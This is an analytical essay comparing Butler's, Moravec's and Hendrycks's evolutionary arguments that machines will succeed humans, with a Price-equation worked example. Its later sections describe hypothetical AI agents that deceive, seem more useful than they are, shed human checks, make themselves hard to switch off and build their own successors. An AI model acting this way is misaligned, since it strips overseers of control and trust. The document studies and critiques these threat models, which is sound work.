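# Natural selection and the replacement of humans by machines: Hendrycks's 2023 argument compared with Butler and Moravec

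## The arguments of Butler, Moravec and Hendrycks in outline

Succession is the replacement of humans by machines as the dominant beings on Earth. One long-standing argument for expecting it borrows from the theory of evolution. Machines differ from one another, people copy the designs that work best and drop the rest, and after enough rounds of copying, the argument goes, machines will surpass the people who built them. Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, published a version of this argument in 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, developed another from 1988 onwards. In March 2023 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy organisation, published a third. He argues that competition among companies and militaries will favour AI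 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that are selfish, deceptive and hard to control.

Butler wrote a mock-solemn letter to a newspaper, Moravec wrote technological forecasts, and Hendrycks wrote a warning with a list of remedies.

### Natural selection and the Lewontin conditions

Butler explained Darwin's theory to New Zealand readers before he applied it to machines. In his dialogue of December 1862, which later appeared in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), one speaker describes the cats that came to the province with European settlers. The cats multiplied because quail were plentiful and no enemy kept their numbers down. The speaker predicts that once the cats have eaten the quail and then the larks, famine will kill the weaker and less cunning ones, the others will go on breeding, and cats in general will gradually become stronger and smarter. Darwin came across the dialogue,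 thought it gave "so clear and accurate a view" of his theory, and sent it to an editor, hoping it would be reprinted.

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out the general conditions for such a process. There are three, and the cats meet all of them:

- **Variation:** individuals differ. Some cats are more cunning than others.
- **Retention:** later individuals resemble earlier ones. Kittens take after their parents.
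- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others. Cunning cats leave more kittens.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, bases his argument on these Lewontin conditions. An appendix gives a stricter version, taken from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, which adds that the trait must be part of the reason its bearers reproduce more. Cunning meets this requirement if it helps a cat to eat, but white paws that cunning cats merely happen to have do not. Where the conditions hold, evolution by natural selection follows, whether or not anyone intends it. The conditions do not mention genes or living things, so they can apply to machines. Fitness then means the rate at which others copy a design, imitate it or keep it in use.

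### Butler's letter and how seriously he meant it

Butler was running a sheep station in New Zealand when *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* on 13 June 1863 under the pseudonym "Cellarius". He compares the rise of machinery, from the lever to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern*, with the slow change of animals and plants, and asks what creature will succeed man "in the supremacy of the earth". He answers that people are building their own successors by giving machines more self-regulating power every year, and that this power will do for machines what intellect did for humans.

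Butler predicts that humans will then be to machines what horses and dogs now are to humans. He expects the machines to treat them well, since machines will need people to feed them, repair them and produce their young, at least until they develop reproductive organs of their own. Yet he then calls for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if readers find this impossible, their servitude has already begun.

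Much of this is comic. Butler treats the knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe as a vestigial organ, and imagines the public's delight at "a fertile union between two steam engines". He also argued the opposite position in "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night thoughts"), which *The Press* printed in July 1865. There he rebukes "a previous correspondent of this paper", meaning himself, for treating machines as creatures with a destiny of their own, and argues that they are additional limbs of the human body. In the same month a London journal, *The Reasoner*, printed an enlarged version of his first letter.

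Butler used both in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), a satire about a traveller in an isolated country whose people have destroyed nearly all their complex machinery. Three chapters, "The Book of the Machines", consist largely of the treatise that persuaded them to do it. The novel sold quickly, and some reviewers took these chapters for an attempt to ridicule Darwin's theory.

Butler denied this twice within a month. In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872 he called the theory that machines will supplant humanity "obviously absurd" and said that he had first developed it "for mere fun". He explained that in *Erewhon* he wanted to show how easily a little ingenuity can defend an absurd proposition. His target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which the theologian Joseph Butler had defended Christianity by comparing it with the course of nature. In the preface to the novel's second edition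 he repeated the denial and described the chapters on machines as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", but did not name the book he had in mind.

These statements show that Butler was not mocking Darwin. They are weaker evidence that he thought the machine theory worthless. He was writing to a man he admired and feared he had offended, so he had good reason to play the idea down. He had also kept returning to it for nine years, and his second view, of machines as limbs, led him to a theory of heredity that he published in *Life and Habit* (1877) and believed to be sound. Scholars still disagree over whether Butler meant to support Darwin or criticise him, as Taylor and Dorin note in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter from their history of ideas about self-reproducing machines. They think his writings express conflicting views that changed over his lifetime, which is probably the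 safest reading.

Butler therefore offers weak support for succession. He presented the argument skilfully but never endorsed it in his own name. His comment to Darwin is even an objection to it, because he thought that someone who strings together enough likenesses between machines and animals can make almost any conclusion look plausible.

Later readers have often overlooked the joke. Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science, said in a 1951 radio talk that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*. The novelist Frank Herbert called the war against thinking machines in the backstory of *Dune* the "Butlerian Jihad", which Sci Phi Journal says is an allusion to Butler. IFLScience reported that the 1863 letter recently circulated on social media again after Peter Wildeford, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, shared it.

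### Moravec's forecast

There is no comparable doubt about Moravec's sincerity. In *Mind Children* (1988) he predicts a "postbiological" world in which humanity's "artificial progeny" have taken its place. He reasons that humans pass on two inheritances, their genes and their culture, and that machines hold and process a growing share of the culture. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can pass from one machine generation to the next without human bodies, and human DNA "will find itself out of a job". Moravec calls this a genetic takeover.

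Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, dated the prediction. He compared the circuitry of the human retina with computer-vision programs that do similar work, and estimated that a billion computations a second would match a retina and ten trillion a whole brain. Machine calculation had been improving about a thousandfold every twenty years. He extended that trend to predict four generations of general-purpose robots. The first, in 2000–2010, would have the mental powers of a reptile, and the next three those of a mammal, a primate and, in 2030–2040, a human. The fourth generation would design its own successors. People would live on taxes from automated industry, in what he calls the "long, comfortable retirement" of the human race, while machine intelligences competed and multiplied across the solar system. Whether humanity will by then have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed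 itself into something new depends, for Moravec, on the reader's point of view. He repeated the forecast in a 1994 talk, *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, and at book length in *Robot* (1999).

Moravec's figures make his case firmer than Butler's, but they cover only computing power. He bases his predicted order in which robots will acquire their abilities on what he calls "a loose parallel" with the evolution of animal intelligence.

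### Hendrycks's two premises and two stories

Hendrycks usually writes for researchers who run experiments on AI systems. This paper, he explains in its first footnote, is for a wide audience, and he simplified the style because he thinks the subject matters to everyone. He builds the argument on two premises:

1. Natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development, because competition and power-seeking can weaken the safety measures by which people would otherwise decide which systems survive.
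2. Evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning that their behavior will spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense. An AI system that takes over a person's job is often selfish in this sense too, even if it has no concept of a person.

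Hendrycks qualifies both premises. He grants that selection sometimes produces cooperation, as it has among ants, so he needs a further argument that AI development is different. He also grants that unprecedented global coordination could end the competition on which the first premise depends. The two premises reinforce each other, since selfish agents would be more likely to take control away from people, who could then do less to hold selection back. He concludes that even if some careful developers build altruistic systems, others will build less altruistic systems that outcompete the altruistic ones.

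Hendrycks thinks selection is certain to occur once the Lewontin conditions hold, and that only its intensity remains open. The intensity matters because a population of AI systems could satisfy all three conditions while selection on it stayed too weak to override what its designers wanted.

Hendrycks illustrates the argument with two invented stories. In the first, a well-funded laboratory called OpenMind discovers a simple algorithm that can learn any task at least as well as a human. Its researchers have thought hard about how to make their systems serve human wellbeing. They sell the algorithm to governments and corporations at a reasonable price, so others have little incentive to develop their own, and OpenMind comes to dominate AI as Google has dominated search. The intentions of a few trustworthy people then shape nearly every human-level AI agent in the world. Hendrycks considers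 this scenario highly improbable.

In the second story, AI agents slowly become cheaper and more capable without such a breakthrough, and many companies adapt them to their own purposes. Each company gives its agents goals and side-constraints, which are limits on how an agent may pursue a goal, such as "don't break the law". Less responsible companies loosen this limit to "don't get caught breaking the law", and their agents generally do better because they have more options. Human overseers check the agents' work at first. After months or years in which nothing needs correcting, companies drop the checks to save money, and later hand the agents bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Firms and countries that hold back lose ground to their competitors.

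Meanwhile, some agents make themselves hard to switch off by becoming essential to power grids or financial systems. Eventually AI systems develop their own successors, and the original designers' intentions no longer matter. Hendrycks introduces this as the realistic one of his two stories, though he also calls it speculative and far from certain.

Hendrycks changes two things at once between the stories, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of competition. OpenMind has no serious rivals, which leaves little room for selection, and its staff are benevolent. A monopoly with less benevolent staff would also escape competition, but it could still end badly for reasons unrelated to evolution.

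### What "inherited" can mean

Hendrycks mentions neither Butler nor Moravec in his text or his 87 references. He takes his evolutionary theory from biologists and philosophers, including Darwin, Lewontin, Richard Dawkins and Godfrey-Smith. His examples of people who welcome succession are contemporary technologists, namely the Google co-founder Larry Page and the AI researchers Jürgen Schmidhuber and Richard Sutton.

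There is therefore no documented borrowing. Resemblance alone would be weak evidence of it, because the idea of evolving machines came easily to people who had read Darwin. Taylor and Dorin collect several cases. In 1860, three years before Butler's letter, the American botanist Asa Gray compared the diversification of boats with that of species. In about 1867, the economist Alfred Marshall described to a Cambridge discussion club a machine that makes others like itself, with slight variations on which natural selection would act.

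In 1879 the novelist George Eliot published a chapter in which self-repairing, self-reproducing machines supersede humanity, and Butler thought she had "cribbed" *Erewhon*. Taylor and Dorin reply that Eliot had read the *Origin* within days of its publication and later became friends with Darwin, so she could easily have reached the idea on her own. Butler had once faced a similar suspicion himself, when many people attributed the success of *Erewhon* to *The Coming Race*, a novel published shortly before it. He answered that he had written almost all of *Erewhon* before he saw the first advertisement for *The Coming Race*, and that he too was surprised by how many small similarities there were.

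Butler may have influenced Hendrycks indirectly, since Turing's remark shows that *Erewhon* had reached computer science by the middle of the twentieth century. The arguments can be compared without establishing such a link. Calling a step in Hendrycks's reasoning inherited here means that Butler or Moravec uses the same step for the same purpose. One example is the gradual growth of dependence, since Butler's machines gain ground "day by day" and so do the agents in Hendrycks's second story. An objection to the older predictions applies to Hendrycks only if his argument shares the step it attacks. For instance, Butler's admission that he had argued from specious analogies weakens Hendrycks's argument only if it also relies on likenesses between machines and animals, and not if AI systems meet the three conditions in their own right.

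## Whether machines and AI systems evolve by natural selection

The argument for succession depends on the claim that machines meet the Lewontin conditions (variation, retention and differential fitness) and that selection therefore works on them as it does on animals. This is a stronger claim than that machines get better, which is often all people mean when they say that machines evolve. Machines do not reproduce as animals do, since people build them in factories, and Butler, Moravec and Hendrycks each deal with this difficulty in a different way.

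### Butler: the clover and the bee

Butler's 1863 letter contains rough versions of all three conditions. Watches differ from "the cumbrous clocks of the thirteenth century" from which they descend, and Butler suggests that they may one day drive clocks to extinction. He adds that usefulness to people has done for machines what natural selection did for plants and animals. However, he also imagines machines with reproductive organs, which does not fit with his remark that the delivery of their young "will remain always in our hands".

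The treatise against machines in *Erewhon* has a good answer to the objection that machines have no reproductive system because they need human help to reproduce. Red clover cannot reproduce unless a bumblebee carries its pollen, but nobody concludes that red clover has no reproductive system, because the bee is part of it. If machines systematically produce other machines with human help, people are part of the machines' reproductive system in the same way.

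The treatise also answers two follow-up objections. The first is that a machine may make thimbles, but no thimble ever made a thimble. The author replies that butterflies do not directly produce butterflies either, but lay eggs that become caterpillars and then chrysalises. The second is that no steam engine has been the sole parent of another. The author replies that an engine is really "a city or society", in which every part has its own special breeders.

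Butler's comparison of machines to clover, which depends on bees for pollination, answers the objection that something that needs outside help cannot reproduce. But a bee carries pollen that already contains the clover's genes and adds nothing to the design of the next plant, whereas an engineer carries the design of the next engine and may change it. The comparison therefore leaves open whether one engine inherits anything from another. To settle that, Butler would have had to explain where the design is kept between one engine and the next.

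### Moravec: a genetic takeover

Moravec thinks the design resides in culture. He took the phrase "genetic takeover" from the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith, who had suggested that the first organisms on Earth were clay crystals. In Cairns-Smith's account, the crystals began to use organic molecules, which eventually took over inheritance and left the clay behind. Moravec thinks DNA is now in the position of the clay. Moravec (1989) devoted a chapter to the idea, *Human Culture*, subtitled "A Genetic Takeover Underway".

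In Moravec's version, culture plays the part of the organic molecules. He argues that culture changes faster than genes, and that printing and later inventions have sped it up. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 1*, Moravec (1998) compares a village and a stone axe with Manhattan and a microprocessor. He writes that biological evolution fitted people for village life over more than a million years, and that culture then produced the city much too fast for biology to keep up. Researchers whose work Nautilus reported similarly argue that genetic change takes decades or centuries, while cultural forces can act within days or years. This supports Moravec's claim about speed, but it doesn't show that machines could carry culture on without people, because the culture these researchers describe is still carried by people.

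An older objection to the whole idea comes from Charles Lumsden and Edward O. Wilson, who argued in 1981 that genes keep culture on a leash. If a culture leads its members to have fewer children, selection will favour people who are choosier about what they learn from others, and this will pull the culture back. However, this process is slow, and it works only while culture depends on human brains. Moravec predicts that this dependence will end.

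A more serious gap is that a takeover of this kind does not require natural selection among machines. Moravec explains how information could pass from one generation of machines to the next, which covers retention. But in his passages on the takeover, the machines compete with human DNA. If a single automated system with no rival machines maintained and rebuilt itself for ever, human culture would have left its human carriers and the takeover would be complete without any machine outcompeting another.

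### Hendrycks: retention without reproduction

Hendrycks takes the conditions one at a time and applies them to AI agents.

Hendrycks expects many AI agents instead of a single all-powerful one, because individuals, companies and armies will want agents that do different things. He adds that mixed groups tend to decide better than single experts, and that several AI systems combined are more accurate than one alone. These benefits show why variety would be useful, but not necessarily that it will exist. Still, two agents with different goals are enough to meet the condition of variation. The amount of variation could be small even with many agents, since a thousand companies may run theirs on the same underlying model.

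On retention, Hendrycks lists several ways an agent can come to resemble an earlier one. Developers can copy a system, or modify it as Google modifies its Chrome browser. An agent can imitate another's behaviour. Even when developers train a new system from scratch, they reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. None of these involves birth, but in Hendrycks's view this does not matter, because the condition requires only that later versions resemble earlier ones.

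Differential fitness is the easiest of the three, since people plainly adopt some AI systems more widely than others.

Butler broadened the idea of reproduction to include the engineer, but Hendrycks drops the requirement altogether and so does not need Butler's bee analogy. This goes beyond Lewontin's own 1970 wording, which refers to survival, reproduction, parents and offspring, and which the philosophers Boudry and Friederich quote in *The Selfish Machine*. Hendrycks follows later theorists who generalised that wording, and he relies on a piece of mathematics to justify doing so.

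### The Price equation

George Price published the equation in 1970. It describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next, and it has no term for genes or parents. Hendrycks appeals to it several times without writing it out:

**Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄**

- **z** is the value of the trait in one agent, **z̄** is the average over all agents, and **Δz̄** is the change in that average after one round of copying.
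- **w** is an agent's fitness, here the number of copies it leaves, and **w̄** is the average fitness.
- **Cov(w, z)** is the covariance of fitness and trait. It is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, and negative if they tend to leave fewer.
- **Δz** is the difference between an agent's copies and the agent itself.
- **E(wΔz)** is the average of w times Δz over all the original agents, so that an agent with many copies counts for more.

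The first term on the right is the effect of selection. The second is the effect of anything that changes the trait during copying.

Suppose z measures how strict an agent's side-constraints are, on a scale with no upper limit. Three agents have z = 0, 0.5 and 1, so their average is 0.5. The agent with z = 0 leaves three copies, the agent with z = 0.5 leaves two, and the agent with z = 1 leaves one. The average z of the six new agents is 2/6, or about 0.33.

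The equation gives the same answer. The average of w times z is (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2/3, and w̄ times z̄ is 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the covariance is −1/3. Dividing by w̄ = 2 gives a change of −1/6. The table compares this case with three others.

| Case | Average copies left by agents with z = 0, 0.5, 1 | Selection term | Copying term | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose agents spread faster | 3, 2, 1 | −1/6 | 0 | 0.33 |
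| Strict agents spread faster | 1, 2, 3 | +1/6 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Loose agents spread faster, but retraining adds 1/6 to every copy | 3, 2, 1 | −1/6 | +1/6 | 0.50 |
| Loose agents spread slightly faster | 2.1, 2, 1.9 | −1/60 | 0 | 0.48 |

Every row meets the Lewontin conditions, yet the average strictness falls in one case, rises in another and stays the same in a third. The equation calculates the change in the average from facts about what spreads and what happens during copying. Those facts determine the direction of the change, and they have to come from outside the equation.

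Selection also reduces the variation it depends on, so it gradually stops unless new variants appear. If the loose agents keep their advantage and nobody retrains anything, the average goes from 0.50 to 0.33, then to 0.21, then to 0.14. The steps get smaller because there are fewer strict agents left to replace. Hendrycks cites the geneticist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the rate of adaptation is proportional to the variation.

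The retraining row shows a weak point in Hendrycks's argument. The stricter conditions in his appendix also require the population to retain variation "without developmental bias". This presumably means that copying does not push the trait systematically one way, so the second term of the equation is zero. Safety training is meant to create such a push. If it works, the trait no longer meets the stricter conditions, so they do not guarantee that it will evolve in the direction selection favours. Hendrycks argues that such training will often fail, but the mathematics does not support those arguments, which are about AI development.

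### Web browsers and car designs

A common objection to conditions this weak is that nearly everything meets them. Hendrycks acknowledges this and tabulates ten examples, including legal systems, musical genres, political parties and car designs. Cars meet the conditions, although nobody expects them to replace humanity. They differ in their engines and bodies, new models build on earlier patents and blueprints, and reliable or economical designs sell more.

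Hendrycks's longest example is the web browser. Early browsers such as Mosaic and Netscape Navigator showed simple pages, and later ones attracted users by adding video, tabs and pop-up blockers. Microsoft protected Internet Explorer by making some websites depend on it and by preventing people from removing it. But pages broke, the browser gained a reputation for being slow and insecure, and people stopped using it. Microsoft issued the last version in 2022 and turned to Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

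Hendrycks uses this history to show that evolution happens outside biology, and it does show that. But it fits poorly with his view of where selection leads. A browser that was hard to remove, which is close to what he fears from AI agents, lost to browsers that served their users better.

Hendrycks answers the general complaint by pointing out that many evolving things, such as cars, are not agents. Others, such as political parties, cannot exist without humans, and others do not compete strongly with us. AI agents could differ on all these points. The reply is fair, but if cars and AI agents both evolve and only AI agents are dangerous, then the danger comes from what AI agents can do. Someone who fears capable agents that do not need people could make much the same case without appealing to natural selection.

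If evolution adds anything to the argument, it is a reason to think that harmful variants will spread even though nobody wants them. Hendrycks's best example is Nazism, an ideology that spread from person to person and led its followers into a war that killed millions of Germans, the people it claimed to benefit. An evolving thing can therefore ruin those who copy it without being an agent. This case and the browser case support opposite conclusions, and AI could meet the three conditions and resemble either one.

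### How Darwinian AI development is

Peter Godfrey-Smith, the philosopher from whom Hendrycks takes his stricter conditions, treats natural selection as a matter of degree. In a 2009 book he describes "Darwinian spaces", which place each evolving population along several dimensions. These include how closely copies resemble their source, whether small changes in design bring small changes in fitness, and whether success depends on an individual's own features or on luck. Most animals are close to the standard case of natural selection. Empires that grow without clearly reproducing are further from it, as are most computer viruses, which copy themselves but have no source of mutations.

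Boudry and Friederich use this framework against Hendrycks. They accept that AI systems meet the minimal conditions, and they praise him for using a rigorous definition where earlier writers had assumed that evolution progresses towards perfection. But they object that he draws conclusions from the standard case, when AI development may be a marginal one.

Boudry and Friederich first argue that borrowing weakens natural selection. An animal inherits from its parents, but a company building a new model can take ideas from all its competitors, especially when some of them publish their work. Lines of descent become mixed, and natural selection, they argue, "loses traction". This conclusion seems hasty. Bacteria pass genes to one another across species, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, and resistance to antibiotics spreads partly in this way. Borrowing makes it harder to tell which lineage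 is most successful, but it can help a successful trait spread, as it does in Hendrycks's scenario, where companies with less capable designs copy the more capable ones.

A better objection is that natural selection builds an eye or an instinct through a long series of small changes, each of which has to survive, whereas engineers can discard a design and start again. Hendrycks answers that fast change is only many iterations in a short time, each still resembling the one before. That accounts for the speed of change but not for a single large jump. His remark about reused datasets and training environments helps more, because it suggests that the answer depends on the trait. A habit that systems pick up from widely shared training data could survive a complete redesign, while a quirk of one particular system would probably disappear.

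Natural selection also needs new variants, and in animals an important source is copying error. DNA replication gets roughly one unit in 100,000 wrong, and repair mechanisms lower that rate at least a hundredfold. Software is copied with very few errors, so its variants must come mainly from somewhere else, and Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks never makes clear where. If engineers design every variant, selection can only act on systems that somebody meant to build.

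Hendrycks notes, while making a different point, that large language models acquired abilities their developers had neither wanted nor foreseen, and that these were discovered only after release. Training can therefore produce variation that nobody designed. This variation gives selection traits to act on that no engineer would have proposed, although it does not arise by random mutation.

Even so, the criticism limits what can be inferred about AI systems from biology. A biologist who knows that a population of birds has undergone selection for a million years can infer a good deal about the birds. Similar inferences about AI systems require evidence that their development has the features that make selection so effective in birds, and showing that it meets the three conditions is not enough.

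### Machines, limbs and firms

To use the Price equation, one has to decide what the individuals are. The title of Lewontin's 1970 article, "The Units of Selection", refers to this choice. The choice is not obvious for machines, and Butler made it in two different ways.

In *Erewhon*, the one serious reply to the treatise against machines describes them as limbs that people keep outside their bodies. Its writer calls man a "machinate mammal", for whom a spade is a longer forearm and a train is a foot that five hundred people may own at once. Butler had already put this view in evolutionary terms in an 1865 article, where he wrote that natural selection preserved the new limbs and incorporated them into human society. On this view, selection acts on people together with their tools, and spades spread because people who have them do better than people who don't.

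On this view, machines do not succeed us, because they are not separate from us. The Erewhonian author instead fears that machines may make the weak as capable as the strong, reduce competition between people, and let the human body dwindle until a man is "nothing but soul and mechanism".

Today the corresponding unit might be the firm together with its AI. Hendrycks expects companies that hand more work to AI to outperform those that don't, so the competition he describes is between companies. Selection among companies would favour AI that serves its company, and an agent that harmed its firm would tend to fail with it. The result could still be bad for everyone else, but it isn't the same as AI agents competing on their own account.

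The comparison with limbs fails in one respect, however, because an arm cannot move from one body to another. A developer can sell the same AI system to thousands of firms, and any of them can replace it and stay in business. An AI system can therefore spread while some of its users fail, or disappear while they thrive, and to that extent it has its own fitness.

An agent also has parts with separate histories. One company may supply the underlying model, another the tools and a third the instructions. This is rather like the steam engine in the treatise, which has special breeders for every component. A claim that "AIs" are evolving towards some trait should specify which of these things is under selection. Hendrycks generally doesn't specify this, and moves between agents, designs and companies depending on the example.

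### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen raised a blunter objection in April 2023, in the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans*. Hendrycks put the chance of doom above 80 per cent, and Cowen could not see how verbal arguments justified such a figure. Evolutionary biology and economics both use many formal models, and he asked why Hendrycks had not built one if the future of the world was at stake.

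Cowen wanted Hendrycks's argument to include two assumptions. The first is that people, at least in the early days, will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He doubted that most people would choose ruthless systems, since most do not look for ruthless employees. The second is that people can offer AI systems something like an employment contract that rewards good work. Economic theory suggests that such contracts can work very well if the agent is indifferent to risk. An agent that dislikes risk will shirk to some extent but still do a fair amount of work. If AI systems shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them, which would also be a form of selection.

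The Price equation does not meet this request. It is an identity that holds for any population, whatever happens to it, so it cannot be used to predict anything until someone specifies how fitness depends on the trait. Cowen's first assumption is a proposal about that dependence. If users prefer agents with strict side-constraints, the covariance is positive and the example gives the result in the second row of the table.

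Hendrycks gives part of an answer when he distinguishes agents that are useful from agents that only appear useful. Users can reward only what they notice, so a model would need at least two traits, how an agent behaves and how it seems to behave, and an estimate of how often they differ. The assumption about contracts is also incomplete, because a contract works only if the agent wants something that the employer can grant or withhold.

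None of this shows that Hendrycks is wrong, but to build a model he would have had to take a position on the points that decide the matter, such as how much market share an agent gains from weaker constraints, how much it loses when caught, and how quickly developers correct it. On Marginal Revolution, Cowen also disputed Hendrycks's anecdotes about badly designed incentives. He called one, about a bounty on cobras in colonial Delhi, "likely outright false".

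### Inevitability and pace

In his letter, Butler treats the eventual rule of machines as certain. He calls it "simply a question of time" and says that no truly philosophic mind can doubt it. He had made a similar argument about animals six months earlier, in his 1862 dialogue. There, the defender of Darwin says that once a reader grants competition and variation, "the rest is a mere matter of time and degree".

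The appeal to long periods of time is reasonable for animals, because the speaker only has to show that creatures as different as the camel and the pig could have arisen by small steps. It doesn't justify predicting that machines will become rulers, because selection may change them greatly over time without producing that particular outcome.

Butler wrote about long timescales. The treatise in *Erewhon* discusses what machines will be like in twenty thousand or a hundred thousand years, and its opponents think the revolution is unlikely within ten thousand.

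Moravec gave a shorter timescale, writing in 1988 that machines would become as complex as humans "within the next century". In 1993 he predicted human-like robots in 2030–2040. By that timetable, the primate-like generation should be arriving now.

As of late 2026, Moravec's timetable looks too slow for software and too fast for robots. AI systems solve research problems in mathematics and complete long programming tasks, which Moravec expected of his final generation of robots. General-purpose robots that can navigate an unfamiliar house and do the chores are still not common in homes. Although Moravec pointed out in *Mind Children* that adult reasoning is easier for computers than a small child's skills of seeing and moving, he still expected robots to acquire abilities in roughly the same order as animals did, which has not happened.

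To meet the stricter test for a takeover, machines must maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. AI systems now help improve machines, but people still build and run the chip factories, power stations and data centres that these systems depend on.

Hendrycks gives no dates, but he too treats selection as certain and only its intensity as uncertain. He says selection will be intense if AI systems adapt quickly, if there are many different ones, or if economic or international competition is fierce.

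This leaves out the direction of selection. The three conditions are equally consistent with strong selection for strict agents and strong selection against them. Hendrycks partly admits this in the same conclusion, where he allows that altruistic AI systems may turn out to be the fittest, or that humans may always control which systems are fittest, but calls both unlikely. That judgement about markets, armies and oversight may be a good one, but it is less certain than the conditions because it does not follow from them.

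Weak selection would also be easy to offset. In the last row of the table, loose agents have only a slight advantage, and the average falls by a sixtieth in one round. A tenth of the retraining needed in the earlier case would cancel that fall.

Hendrycks measures the pace of evolution in generations instead of years. He writes that AI systems might modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour, and that millions or billions of generations could pass within a human lifetime. But however fast the copying is, a round of selection lasts until some variants displace others. As long as companies and their customers decide which systems to adopt, each round takes weeks or months. Evolution at the speed Hendrycks describes would require AI systems to test, copy and discard one another without waiting for people.

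## Who does the selecting

For now, people do most of the testing, copying and discarding of AI systems. The argument for succession depends heavily on who does the selecting. Selection by an engineer who wants obedient machines and selection by an army that wants lethal ones can both meet the Lewontin conditions, but they will produce very different machines.

In Hendrycks's argument, institutions do the selecting, mainly companies and militaries. This seems to be his main departure from the older writers, though only a partial one. Moravec was already writing about competing robotic companies in the 1990s, and Butler had explained in 1872 how competition can push people into breeding machines they have reason to fear.

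### Butler: self-interest under competition

The treatise in *Erewhon* argues that machines with no will of their own could gain power over people by being useful: "they serve that they may rule". According to the treatise, machines bear people no grudge for destroying a whole class of them, provided that people build a better class in its place. The people who suffer are those who neglect machinery or make do with inferior kinds.

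Butler argues that animals improve because they struggle with one another and the weaker ones die. Machines cannot struggle, so people do it for them by "encouraging the good and destroying the bad". Anyone who stops is "left behind in the race of competition" and may even die.

For Butler, people select machines out of self-interest, and competition removes much of their freedom to choose otherwise. Hendrycks makes the same point about competition when he predicts that firms and countries that hold back will lose ground. But Butler has no account of organisations. His selector is "man", who is inventor, buyer and victim at once, so he never considers whether a manufacturer might gain from a machine while everyone else loses.

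Butler's line about serving in order to rule also implies that machines have a strategy. Boudry and Friederich discuss a similar claim about dogs, that the genes of cocker spaniels manipulate breeders into copying them by producing cute puppies. They call such talk gratuitous, because breeders' liking for floppy ears is enough of an explanation. It helps mainly where no intelligent agent does the selecting. The criticism applies to Butler's phrase, since steam engines spread because people wanted them. It doesn't apply to the trap he describes, in which each person gains by adopting better machines and everyone ends up unable to do without them, because that can happen even if the machines have no strategy.

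### Moravec: from the factory to the free market

In Moravec's forecast, the selector changes as the robots improve. He expects the first generation to run fixed programs, with skills learned beforehand on larger computers under human supervision. The second generation will learn on the job, guided by what he calls conditioning suites, sets of small programs that encourage some behaviours and discourage others. These programs will interact in ways too complex to predict, so manufacturers will have to test many candidates. Testing them on real robots would be slow and might endanger the testers. Moravec therefore expects factory supercomputers to screen the candidates in simulation.

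In the third generation, the robot carries the simulator itself and rehearses a task many times before attempting it. By the fourth, an owner can tell a robot to "make a smarter robot" and leave it to work out how. At each stage, machines take over some of the selection that people supervised at the factory. This can happen without competition, because delegation is quicker.

In *Robot* (1999), Moravec argues that robotic industries in a completely free market would compete for matter, energy and space, and would drive the prices of all three beyond human reach. People would be "squeezed out of existence" without any robot attacking them. He compares humans with the marsupials of South America, most of which died out after a land bridge let in competitors from the north. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted the passage in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*,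 a much-discussed warning that Wired published in April 2000.

The argument requires people to have lost both their jobs in the industries and their ownership of them. Someone who owned a share of a robotic mining company would grow richer as the price of ore rose. Moravec gives a different answer later in the same passage, where he says that no real market is completely free and that governments could support people for a long time by taxing the robots' output.

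Moravec expects no such protection beyond Earth, where robot operations abandoned by their owners will carry on by themselves and become "superintelligent wildlife", which is another name for feral AI. He had described the whole sequence, from supervised testing through market competition to selection without people, well before Hendrycks.

### What Hendrycks changes

In Moravec's market, humanity has retired and the companies run themselves, whereas in Hendrycks's second story executives and officials still approve every transfer of power to AI. They do so because their rivals are doing the same. A clothing company that insisted on manual looms, he writes, would soon lose to one with industrial looms, and companies that keep people in jobs AI does better will lose in the same way.

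Hendrycks thinks this process has already made AI harder to control. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its makers could inspect. Twenty years later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and could learn other games too, but nobody could tell why it chose a particular move. Researchers who used to talk of "designing" AI systems now talk of "steering" them. Hendrycks says developers gave up this control voluntarily because they were competing to build the most impressive models.

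The history shows developers trading transparency for performance, but it is weaker evidence that competition made them do it. Learned systems worked better, so a single laboratory with no rivals would probably have switched to them too, though perhaps later and more cautiously.

The ideas that institutions do the selecting and that competition constrains the people who choose both predate Hendrycks. He adds a period in which human-run institutions hand over control while still nominally in charge, and he gives armies a much larger role.

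### The state as brake and as competitor

Moravec sees the state mainly as a restraint on the market that keeps people alive. Hendrycks also wants governments to act as a restraint, but in his account they also compete with one another and buy AI for their armed forces.

Judging by Hendrycks's own figures, military buying probably still had little influence on AI when he wrote. Companies worldwide invested $93.5 billion in AI in 2021, up from $12.7 billion in 2015. He puts annual AI spending at about $1.3 billion for the Pentagon and $1.6 billion for the Chinese military, together about 3 per cent of the corporate total.

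The more serious difficulty is that states have no authority above them. If companies race to cut corners, a government can fine them all, so that none falls behind by obeying, but nobody can do the same when governments race each other. Moravec's brake would then fail just when rivalry was fiercest, a possibility he does not consider in his passage on taxes.

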